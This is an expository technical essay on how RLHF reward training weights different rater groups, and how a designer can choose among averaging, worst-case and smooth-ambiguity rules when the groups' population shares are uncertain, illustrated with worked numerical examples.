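# Aggregating human feedback when the population weights of raters are uncertain

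## Rater pools, population weights and a worked example

Companies train language models partly on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked. These people are the rater pool. The target population is the people whose preferences the model should serve, and the rater pool may not match it. For example, the pool may have a larger share of students or programmers. When groups want different things from a model, someone has to decide how much weight each group gets, but often nobody knows the right proportions, for instance because the product has no users yet.

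A designer in that position can average over the possible proportions, guard against the worst of them, or compromise between the two with what economists call smooth ambiguity aversion. In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities or shares are right, while risk is a gamble with known odds. Decision theorists developed all three approaches for uncertain probabilities, but the formulas also work for population shares because a group's share enters the arithmetic just as a probability does. Shares, like probabilities, are never negative and add up to one.

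### From comparisons to a trained model

The training procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still under revision in November 2026, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts what people will like. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods after a model's initial training, including imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF is still the main method where quality is a matter of style or preference, which is also where raters have the most room to disagree.

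The data are pairwise comparisons, in which a rater chooses between two answers. Comparisons are popular because people find choosing much easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the rater prefers, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change.

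To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so we cannot learn from comparisons where a rater's zero lies. This causes trouble once several groups are involved.

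The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers fit it by making the observed choices as probable as possible, that is, by minimizing the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

In the last step they train the policy, the model's rule for answering, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). They look for the policy that maximizes

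average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step, and τ is a positive number that the developers choose. Some methods, direct preference optimization above all, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly, but they start from the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same responses,

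KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

with the sum running over the responses y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Say the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms the divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Measured in the other direction it is about 0.51, and this asymmetry is one reason why KL divergence is not a true distance, although engineers often call it one.

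The penalty is included because a reward model only approximates what people like. Maximizing its scores without a penalty can lead to what Lambert calls over-optimization, where the policy produces repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense. The KL term penalizes the policy for putting a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The optimal policy is given exactly by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(reward / τ) and rescaling, so a change in probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2 τ.

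### Pooling the data already sets weights

Nothing in this recipe mentions groups. The loss is an average over every comparison in the dataset, whoever made it. If group A supplied a share s of the comparisons and group B supplied the rest, the average splits in two:

loss = s × (average loss on A's comparisons) + (1 − s) × (average loss on B's comparisons)

A developer who pools the data without choosing weights still weights each group by its share of the data. Those shares may reflect only who signed up for the rating work or who completed the most comparisons per hour.

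Changing the groups' weights can reverse which response the reward model scores higher. Suppose A's raters prefer the first of two responses 90% of the time and B's raters prefer it 20% of the time. If A supplies 80% of the comparisons, the first response wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of them, and the reward model scores it 1.15 points above the second. If A supplies 20%, the first response wins 34% and scores 0.66 points below the second, even though neither group's preferences have changed. Near a tie, a small change in the weights can have a large effect. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of almost equal size with opposite favorites and shows that training without a KL penalty puts all the probability on the slightly larger group's favorite.

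However, pooling weights votes, so it only partly reflects how strongly each group prefers a response. If A supplies 40% of the comparisons in the same two groups, the first response wins 48% overall, and the reward model ranks it second. But if the two groups' scores are on a common scale, A's 90% means a gap of 2.20 points in favor of the first response, and B's 20% means a gap of 1.39 points against it. The weighted average of those gaps, 0.4 × 2.20 − 0.6 × 1.39, is slightly positive, so averaging the groups' rewards ranks the first response first, while fitting one reward model to their pooled choices with the same weights ranks it second.

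Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the average probability that it beats the alternatives when a random rater judges. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money, so average welfare falls.

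Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as a reward model for a "mythical" user, the single person whose tastes would best explain everybody's choices. This user may not resemble any real user. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third mildly like medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a higher average reward than medium ones, but medium beats either about 50.3% of the time, based on the example's numbers.

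Shirali and colleagues also show that a developer cannot learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many it collects. A developer who wants to set the weights deliberately therefore needs some information about which rater made which comparison.

### Group rewards and the value of a policy

Suppose, then, that the designer can tell the groups apart and knows how well each policy serves each of them. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give every rater i a separate reward function r_i. The group reward of a policy π for group g is then a plain average:

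R_g(π) = the mean of r_i(x, y) over the members i of g, the prompts x, and the responses y that π gives

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, define the same quantity for a single prompt and call it group welfare.

The population weights are shares w_g, one per group, that add to one. They combine the group rewards into a single value:

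V_w(π) = Σ w_g R_g(π)

With two groups, where group A has share a, V_w is a × R_A + (1 − a) × R_B. If the weights are the groups' true shares of the target population, V_w is the average reward of a randomly chosen member. For a model that must treat everyone the same, Shirali and colleagues recommend maximizing this average minus a KL penalty. Any other weights would count some people more than others, which they think requires a strong justification.

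They also argue for a weighted sum on the grounds that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fix a zero for rewards. Under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) ranks responses in the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparison data. Ranking by the lowest group reward doesn't have this property. Adding three points to all of B's rewards, for example, fits the comparison data equally well. For any fixed weights, this raises every policy's V_w by the same amount, so the ranking by V_w stays the same. But it can change which group is worse off under a given policy, and therefore the ranking by lowest group reward.

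Uncertainty about the weights brings this problem back even for V_w, because the extra three points add more to V_w when B's share is larger. Of the rules below, only plain averaging is unaffected by such a shift. Stretching one group's scale affects all of them, since doubling B's rewards has much the same effect as giving B more weight. These rules therefore need rewards with a common zero and a common unit, which comparisons alone do not supply. Direct ratings may come closer, if people use the rating scale in similar ways. Brodkey and colleagues, for example, trained on simulated comparisons between four coffees and then measured welfare with real tasters' scores.

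### Three rules for uncertain weights

There are two ways to describe what a designer knows about w. One is a set W of plausible weights, which contains every weight vector that the evidence does not rule out. The technical literature calls this an ambiguity set. Alignment research also uses the term, though often for a different unknown. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026), the set contains candidate models of people's preferences, and training optimizes against the worst of them. Kim and colleagues come closer to the present problem by using comparison data to infer a set of feasible population shares for groups that they define by favorite response.

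The other description is a second-order belief, a probability distribution μ over weight vectors. It is harder to justify than the set because it also specifies how likely each vector is.

The averaging rule uses the belief and nothing else. The designer chooses the policy with the highest expected value:

maximize over π: Σ μ(w) V_w(π)

with the sum running over the possible weight vectors w.

The worst-case rule over plausible weights uses only the set. The designer looks up each policy's lowest value within W and chooses the policy for which that lowest value is highest:

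maximize over π: min V_w(π) for w in W

The decision theory behind this rule uses probabilities in place of population shares. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes the criterion as comparing minimal expected utilities across a set of priors and traces it to a 1989 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. If W contains every possible weight vector, the minimum is always reached at a vector that gives one group all the weight. The rule then becomes the worst-case rule over groups, which chooses the policy with the highest minimum R_g and needs no information about population shares.

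The smooth rule comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. It uses the belief μ again, but passes each value through a function φ before averaging:

maximize over π: Σ μ(w) φ(V_w(π))

The function φ is increasing, so higher values are always better. For a designer who dislikes ambiguity, it is also concave, so it flattens as values rise. A point gained under unfavorable weights therefore counts for more than a point gained under favorable ones, which favors policies whose value varies less with the weights. If φ is a straight line, the rule ranks policies the same way as the averaging rule.

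Developers face much the same choice when they are unsure of the reward model itself. A common precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three methods from earlier work: taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

### The example

Two groups, A and B, rate responses on comparable scales from 0, the worst conceivable response, to 10, the best conceivable. These endpoints fix both the zero and the unit. The designer must choose one of three finished policies for everyone and cannot randomize among them. Any KL penalty was already applied during training.

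The policy named Bold suits group A perfectly (reward 10) and is useless to group B (reward 0). Compromise gives A 7 and B 4. Cautious gives a mediocre 4.5 whichever group the user belongs to.

A's share of the target population is unknown. The designer's second-order belief μ gives probability one half to a share of 0.4 and one half to a share of 0.8. For rules that use a set of plausible shares, the set is the range from 0.4 to 0.8. Each policy's value is linear in the share, so its lowest value is always at one end of that range, and calculations need only the two endpoints.

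| Policy | Reward for A | Reward for B | V_w if A's share is 0.4 | V_w if A's share is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Compromise | 7 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Cautious | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

For Compromise at a share of 0.4, for instance, the value is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.2.

A designer who knew the share could choose easily, since Bold has the highest value when the share is 0.8 and Compromise has the highest when it is 0.4. When the share is unknown, different rules lead to different choices. Widening the set of plausible shares to everything between 0 and 1 changes the answer again.

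## Why the weights are uncertain and what data can settle

Even a company with thousands of raters may only be able to say that A's share is between 0.4 and 0.8, because collecting more comparisons does little to resolve most of the uncertainty about the weights. The company may not know who will use the model. The raters may have joined in a way that favors some groups over others. The data may not show which group a rater belongs to. People who agree on all of these facts may still disagree about how much each group ought to count.

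Better data can reduce uncertainty about who the users are, how raters were recruited and which groups the raters belong to. How much each group ought to count is a normative question. A survey can measure people's opinions on it, but those opinions don't settle it.

### What the raters are for

The facts a designer needs depend partly on the normative question of what raters' judgments are for. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that researchers rarely make this clear. Raters might extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence, or hold a kind of authority, and "the right weights" means something different in each case.

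Under extension, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case. For example, in the 2022 InstructGPT project, OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They compared applicants' judgments with their own and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. The right weights are the ones that bring the pool's combined judgment closest to the designers', because there is no target population to represent. Coyne thinks worries about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced here.

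If raters supply evidence, their weights depend on what the evidence is about. A pharmacist should count for more than a layperson on whether a stated drug dose is correct, whatever share of the users are pharmacists. Whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song depends on what the community thinks, so the right weights are population shares. For judgments of harm, a wide variety of raters can matter more than the right proportions, because sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how an answer would hurt them.

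Raters with authority give the developer a reason to act on their judgments because of who they are, even if the developer thinks they are mistaken. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Their authority depends on their being a random or representative group, so population shares are the natural starting point for their weights, though fairness may be a reason to give small groups more. Reweighting can correct an estimate of what people prefer, but if a pool's authority comes from how the developer chose its members, adjusting the weights afterwards may not give it that authority.

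V_w with population shares as weights therefore suits raters who hold authority or who supply evidence about what people prefer, but it does not suit everything a model does. Coyne would, for example, leave a model's tone mostly to its designers and take binding public input on whether it should engage with political controversies. A developer who followed this advice would need several sets of weights for one model, and would still have to decide how much each quality counts relative to the others. Coyne accepts this, and suggests asking again whether the designers, people with evidence, or people with authority should make that decision.

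Existing datasets often mix the roles. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own. If different raters applied different standards, part of the disagreement between groups reflects how people read the instructions, and no choice of weights corrects for that.

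### Who the raters and users are

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare three public datasets of human preferences: HH, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022; PRISM; and their own Community Alignment, which Meta released.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Comparisons not in English | Raters in demographically balanced subsets |
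|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 0% | none |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% | 473 (US and UK) |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% | 2,215 (US, France, Italy, Brazil and India) |

HH's raters made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, or nearly 1% of the dataset per rater. Community Alignment is far more varied, but its raters had still taken paid work on a data-labeling platform. The balanced subsets match on age, gender and ethnicity, but Zhang and colleagues avoid calling them representative. They also surveyed 15,000 people, matching the five countries on education and region as well, but that survey is separate from the dataset.

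Pooling the data from the five countries would give some of them weights out of proportion to their populations. *PALMs* (2026), which trains a separate model for each country, reports in its appendix that it uses 97,252 preference pairs from the Italian data, 94,380 from the Brazilian and 192,696 from the Indian. Brazil has more than three times as many people as Italy, and India about 25 times as many.

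Researchers also change a pool after recruiting it, usually to remove careless raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, and dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Removing inconsistent raters here therefore shifts weight toward people who see more harm. Keeping everyone isn't clearly better, since some answers may not express a preference at all. For example, one rater in PRISM scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

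Laboratories that ask the public for input face similar limits. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank responses, and used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges in *Collective alignment* (2025) that this requirement and others introduced selection bias.

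The makeup of the user population is also hard to determine, partly because it keeps changing. Among ChatGPT users with typically masculine or feminine first names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Weights that matched this split in January 2024 would have been off by 15 percentage points by July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was also growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

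Even a company with full access to its own logs has incomplete data about its users. OpenAI doesn't collect its users' gender, so it estimates gender from first names, and its age figures cover only users who reported their age. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex. Several of its charts count messages instead of people, and a designer's choice between the two is partly normative. Weighting by messages brings V_w closer to the average reward across conversations than across users, so someone who writes fifty messages a day counts far more than someone who writes one a week.

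Reweighting by group also requires knowing which group gave each judgment. HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset, at first contained only the mean of five raters' scores, which made such reweighting impossible. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update added the individual ratings, and urges other developers to release theirs. But the recorded rater characteristics may be the wrong ones. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected ten people's judgments on each of many everyday dilemmas. It reports that how often raters chose an action showing a given trait hardly varied between the recorded demographic groups, so reweighting by those groups would have changed little.

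AI judges don't remove the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to predict what fraction of a target population would prefer one response to another. Their method works for any population, so someone has to choose one. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label most of their data by answering as randomly sampled personas, so the mix of personas served as the population weights. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that synthetic judgments move decisions away from the people who contribute data and toward the judge model and whoever prompts it.

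### Sampling error and selection

Suppose a pool has 700 raters from group A and 300 from group B. If they were a random sample of the target population, the standard error of A's share would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 0.0145. A 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.03 on either side of 0.7. With ten times as many raters, it would extend about 0.01.

Raters are rarely a random sample, though, and A's members may be more willing to join than B's, or less. Say they are k times as likely to join. The pool then has k times too many A raters for every B rater, and we can undo this by counting each B rater k times:

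A's share of the target population = 700 / (700 + 300k)

If k is 1, the share is 0.7. If A's members were 3.5 times as likely to join as B's, it is 700 / 1,750, or 0.4. If they were only 0.58 times as likely, it is 0.8. A designer who can only narrow k to between 0.58 and 3.5 must therefore consider the whole range in the worked example, from 0.4 to 0.8. A ratio of 3.5 is not extreme, since it would arise if 7% of A's members and 2% of B's were willing to do this kind of work.

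Recruiting more raters in the same way would not help, because k does not depend on the size of the pool. The pool also contains no information about k, so that information has to come from other sources, such as user records or a survey of randomly chosen people.

The selection ratio can easily change the decision. Bold has a higher value than Compromise when A's share is above 4/7 (about 0.57), which corresponds to k below 1.75. A designer who assumes that A's population share is the same as its 0.7 share of the pool will choose Bold. But if A's members were twice as likely to join, A's population share is 0.54 and Compromise has the higher value.

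### Reweighting to known totals

Survey researchers usually adjust an unbalanced sample by post-stratification, which reweights it to known population totals. They sort respondents into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree, and calculate a result for each cell. Then they average these results, weighting each cell by its share of the population rather than its share of the sample.

If good records put A's share of the target population at 0.5, for instance, each A rater gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71, and each B rater a weight of 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67. When training a reward model, the developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by its rater's weight. (If some raters made more comparisons than others, the weights have to allow for that as well.)

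*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which applies the method to web pages, names two assumptions that the method requires. The researcher has to know how large each cell is in the target population, and the sampled members of a cell have to resemble the rest of that cell. A company whose product has no users yet will struggle to determine the cell sizes. The second assumption fails when people's willingness to join the sample depends on a trait that nobody recorded.

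Suppose A consists of people who like blunt answers, a preference that no record shows, and the company knows only its raters' ages. Half of the target population is under 40. A's members make up 60% of the younger half and 20% of the older half, so they are 40% of the whole population. At every age, they are 3.5 times as likely as B's members to join the rater pool. A pool of 1,000 will then have, on average, 625 younger raters, 525 of them from A, and 375 older raters, 175 of them from A.

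The company notices that it has too many young raters and reweights the two age groups to count for half each. This lowers A's effective weight from 0.70 to about 0.65, but the correct weight is 0.40. Age explains only a small part of the imbalance because A's members are overrepresented among both younger and older raters. The pool now matches the population on age, so it may look more trustworthy than it is. Recording more traits helps to the extent that they correlate with the difference in taste, but dividing raters by more traits leaves fewer in each group.

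Reweighting also can't recover preferences that raters had no chance to express. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values, or none put physical and economic security ahead of self-expression. A rater who wants a religious answer to a question about grief, but sees four secular ones, will still pick one. In the study, models trained on such data barely learned to favor any particular set of values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses with diverse values, the fine-tuned models' win rates rose from near chance to between 70% and 90%, as judged by another AI model.

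### What pooled comparisons show about group shares

When the records don't show who belongs to which group, a designer can still try to work out the groups' sizes from the comparisons. Kim and colleagues consider a prompt with M possible responses, assume that every rater has a complete ranking of them, and put people with the same favorite in one group. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, the group shares may remain unknown. Take three responses and two imaginary populations:

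| Population | Rankings, best response first | Share whose favorite is 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | one third 1-2-3, one third 2-1-3, one third 3-1-2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Divided | two thirds 1-2-3, one third 3-2-1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 2 to 3. The comparisons look identical even though response 2 is the favorite of a third of the even population and of nobody in the divided one. If the developer had recorded who made each comparison, a single rater who chose response 2 over both others would have ruled out the divided population.

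Anonymous comparisons do still set limits on the shares. Let u_i be the lowest share of the vote that response i gets against any other response. Then

w_i ≤ u_i

where w_i is the share of people whose favorite is i. These people vote for i in every comparison, so its vote can never fall below their share. In both populations above, u is 2/3 for response 1 and 1/3 for each of the others. Up to two thirds of people may therefore have response 1 as their favorite. At least one third must, because the other two responses can account for no more than two thirds between them.

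Kim and colleagues propose a policy that gives each response a probability in proportion to its bound:

π(i) = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M)

Here the rule gives the three responses probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Proportionality is measured by the lowest ratio of a response's probability to the share of people whose favorite it is. A value of 1 means exact proportion. In the even population, a third of people favor response 2 and see it a quarter of the time, a ratio of 0.75. In the divided population, two thirds favor response 1 and see it half of the time, also a ratio of 0.75. The rule always achieves at least 1 divided by the sum of the bounds, and no policy that uses only the bounds can guarantee more.

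This is a worst-case argument over a set of plausible weights, but it protects proportionality rather than V_w. Suppose 60% of people value one response at 10 and the other at 0, while the remaining 40% have the reverse values. Always giving the majority's favorite gives a V_w of 6. Giving the two responses 60% and 40% of the time gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4, or 5.2. A designer who already knows the weights and wants the highest V_w therefore has no reason to randomize, so randomizing needs another justification, such as fairness to the minority.

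With only two responses, the bounds add up to one and the rule is exactly proportional. With M responses, where M is greater than two, no method that relies on anonymous comparisons can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its proportional share. If every comparison is a 50-50 tie, the data don't favor any response, and the safest policy gives each one a probability of 1/M. But such ties can also occur when half of the population ranks one response first and the other half ranks it last. That response's proportional share is 1/2, so a probability of 1/M is only 2/M of its share. For 20 responses, the guarantee is at most 0.1.

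Actual preferences usually cause fewer problems. Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons, fitted a policy, and calculated its win rate, which is how often its recommendation would beat a film chosen at random. The proportional rule had a win rate of 0.599 and a proportionality of 0.487. Standard training without a KL penalty had a higher win rate, 0.778, but a proportionality of 0, because it puts all the probability on one film.

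The bounds in this test averaged 0.189 per film, nearly four times the true average share, which must be 0.05 for 20 films. By themselves, the bounds would have guaranteed a proportionality of only about 0.26. Kim and colleagues also add a parameter that shifts probability toward the responses with the highest bounds. Increasing it raised the win rate to 0.778 and lowered proportionality to 0.

The rule also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group with share w can raise its favorite's probability to at most (1 + w) / 2, whereas under standard training a minority can sometimes raise it to 1.

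The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for two simulated groups that made up 80% and 20% of the raters. The rule should have been almost exactly proportional, but its measured proportionality was 0.14 when the groups wanted different levels of expertise and 0.50 when they wanted different styles. Direct preference optimization scored 0.13 and 0.38. The researchers attribute the small differences largely to noise from the AI model that sorted the responses by group.

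These shares describe the people who made the comparisons. If A's members were more likely to join the pool, even a perfect estimate of the pool's make-up would overstate A's share of the target population, and the designer would still need an estimate of k.

### Turning the evidence into a set or a belief

The worst-case rule over plausible weights needs a set W. The simplest way to build one is to give each group's share a lower and an upper limit and keep every weight vector that respects the limits and adds up to one. Upper limits can come from the u_i, and both kinds can come from a range for k, as with the 0.4 and 0.8 above. It is easy to find a policy's lowest value within such a set by starting every group at its lower limit and then giving the remaining weight to the groups in order of reward, lowest first, filling each to its upper limit before moving to the next.

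Another common choice is a KL ball, which contains every weight vector within a certain divergence of a best estimate ŵ:

W = all w with KL(w ‖ ŵ) ≤ ε

The radius ε controls how cautious the designer is. If ŵ is the pool's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a radius of about 0.002 covers the sampling error of 1,000 raters at the 95% level. The radius has to be about 0.19, roughly a hundred times as large, to include a share of 0.4 for A. Statistical theory gives the smaller radius, but the larger one depends on a judgment about selection into the pool.

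A KL ball is convenient when there are many groups, since one number replaces a long list of limits. However, it expands in every direction. The ball that lets A's weight fall to 0.4 also lets it rise to about 0.95, even if the designer has good reason to think that A is overrepresented in the pool. And if ŵ gives a group no weight because none of its members joined, the divergence is infinite for any w that gives the group some weight. No finite radius can therefore account for a missing group, although its members may be the people a cautious designer worries about most.

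The averaging rule and the smooth rule need a second-order belief μ. For shares, the standard choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_g per group and a density proportional to

w_1^(α_1 − 1) × w_2^(α_2 − 1) × … × w_G^(α_G − 1)

for G groups. The average share of group g is α_g divided by the sum of all the parameters, and the larger that sum is, the more tightly the belief concentrates around the average. Parameters of 1 and 1 make every share of A equally likely. To update on a random sample, the designer simply adds the number of raters from each group, which here gives 701 and 301. This belief has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.0145, so it reflects sampling error and nothing else.

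A designer who is worried about selection needs a much less certain belief about A's share. The belief in the worked example has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has parameters 3 and 2, which add up to only 5, so a thousand raters who chose to join may leave the designer about as unsure of A's share as five randomly chosen people would. However, the Dirichlet distribution gives a 36% probability to shares below 0.4 or above 0.8, which the worked example treats as impossible.

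Dirichlet distributions also can't represent every reasonable belief. Under them, if one group's share turns out higher than expected, every other group's expected share goes down. But a designer might think that older people and rural people are either both underrepresented in the pool or both not, so their shares should rise and fall together. The designer can represent this belief better by putting probabilities on how likely each group was to join and calculating the shares from those. For example, giving k an even chance of being 3.5 or 0.58 can produce the belief in the worked example.

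## Averaging over the possible weights

A designer who follows the averaging rule needs only one number per group from the second-order belief. V_w is linear in the weights, so the sum over weight vectors and the sum over groups can change places:

Σ μ(w) V_w(π) = Σ μ(w) Σ w_g R_g(π) = Σ w̄_g R_g(π)

Here w̄_g is the mean of group g's weight under the belief μ. A policy's expected value is therefore its value at the mean weights, and does not depend on how widely the belief is spread around them.

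In the worked example, A's share is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, so its mean is 0.6. At that share, Bold is worth 6, Compromise 5.8 and Cautious 4.5, so the designer chooses Bold by a small margin. If the mean share is a, Bold is worth 10a and Compromise 4 + 3a, so Bold wins whenever a exceeds 4/7. Cautious wins only if a is below 1/6.

Every other belief with a mean of 0.6 leads to the same choice. The designer might be certain that the share is exactly 0.6, or might think there is a 60% chance that all users are in A and a 40% chance that they are all in B. Bold comes first in both cases, even though under the second belief there is a 40% chance that it will be useless to everybody.

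Adding a KL penalty does not change this, because the penalty does not depend on the weights. A developer who has a reward model r_g for each group can train one policy in the usual way on the combined reward Σ w̄_g r_g(x, y).

The spread of the weights can matter again if the group rewards are also uncertain and vary with the weights. The mean of w_g × R_g is then the mean weight times the mean reward, plus the covariance of w_g and R_g. For example, B might be large only if the product attracts many casual users, who mind a bad answer less than B's core members do. Multiplying B's mean weight by its mean reward would then make Bold look worse than it is.

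### Mean weights and pool weights

A designer can follow the averaging rule without assuming that the rater pool matches the population. In the earlier example, 70% of the 1,000 raters belong to A. A designer who takes 70% to be A's share of the population values Bold at 7 and Compromise at 6.1, a difference of 0.9. The designer whose mean for that share is 0.6 also chooses Bold, but by only 0.2, and would choose Compromise if they suspected slightly more strongly that A's members were keener to join the pool.

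The designer also has to convert each possible selection ratio into a share before averaging, because V_w is linear in the share and not in the ratio. Suppose the belief about A's share comes from an even chance that A's members were 3.5 times or 0.58 times as likely to join as B's. The mean of those two ratios is 2.04, which corresponds to a share of 0.53, where Compromise wins. Converting each ratio first gives a mean share of 0.6.

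### The Bayesian argument

The usual defense of averaging comes from Bayesian decision theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage put into its classic form in 1954. Savage listed conditions that a reasonable person's preferences should meet, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them acts as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. As Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) summarize in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Bayesians conclude that people who don't know the probabilities should adopt some anyway, because they can't meet the conditions otherwise.

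One condition is completeness, which requires the designer to be able to rank any two options, including imaginary ones. The rankings must also be transitive, so a designer who prefers Bold to Compromise and Compromise to Cautious must prefer Bold to Cautious. Completeness lets the designer rank two options as equally good, but not leave them unranked. Someone who knows only that A's share is between 0.4 and 0.8 might well want to leave Bold and Compromise unranked.

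Savage's sure-thing principle is more controversial, though its simple form sounds harmless: if you would prefer one option however a question turns out, you should prefer it before you know the answer. For example, Compromise beats Cautious whether A's share is 0.4 (5.2 against 4.5) or 0.8 (6.4 against 4.5), so a designer who doesn't know which of these is the true share should prefer Compromise.

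Under the stronger form, circumstances in which two options lead to the same result should not influence the choice between them. Suppose the company might cancel the launch and release an older model instead, whichever policy the designer picked. The older model's value should then not affect the choice between Bold and Compromise. A designer who looks only at the lowest possible value breaks this requirement. If the older model is worth 10, Compromise has the better worst case, 5.2 against 4, but if it is worth 3, the policies tie because both have a worst case of 3.

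Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 version of the theory has a similar condition called independence. If the designer prefers Bold to Compromise, they must also prefer a coin flip between Bold and Cautious to one between Compromise and Cautious.

Together with some more technical conditions, these imply that a person has a single probability for every event, which shows in the bets they would accept. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already defended this idea with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Say a designer is sure that A's share is either 0.4 or 0.8, and offers two tickets for 40 cents each, one paying $1 if the share is 0.4 and the other paying $1 if it is 0.8. Someone who buys both pays 80 cents and always collects $1, so the designer loses 20 cents. The designer can prevent this by setting prices that add up to $1, or by charging more for a ticket than they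 would pay for it. In the second case they have no single probability, so the argument works only if people ought to buy and sell at the same price.

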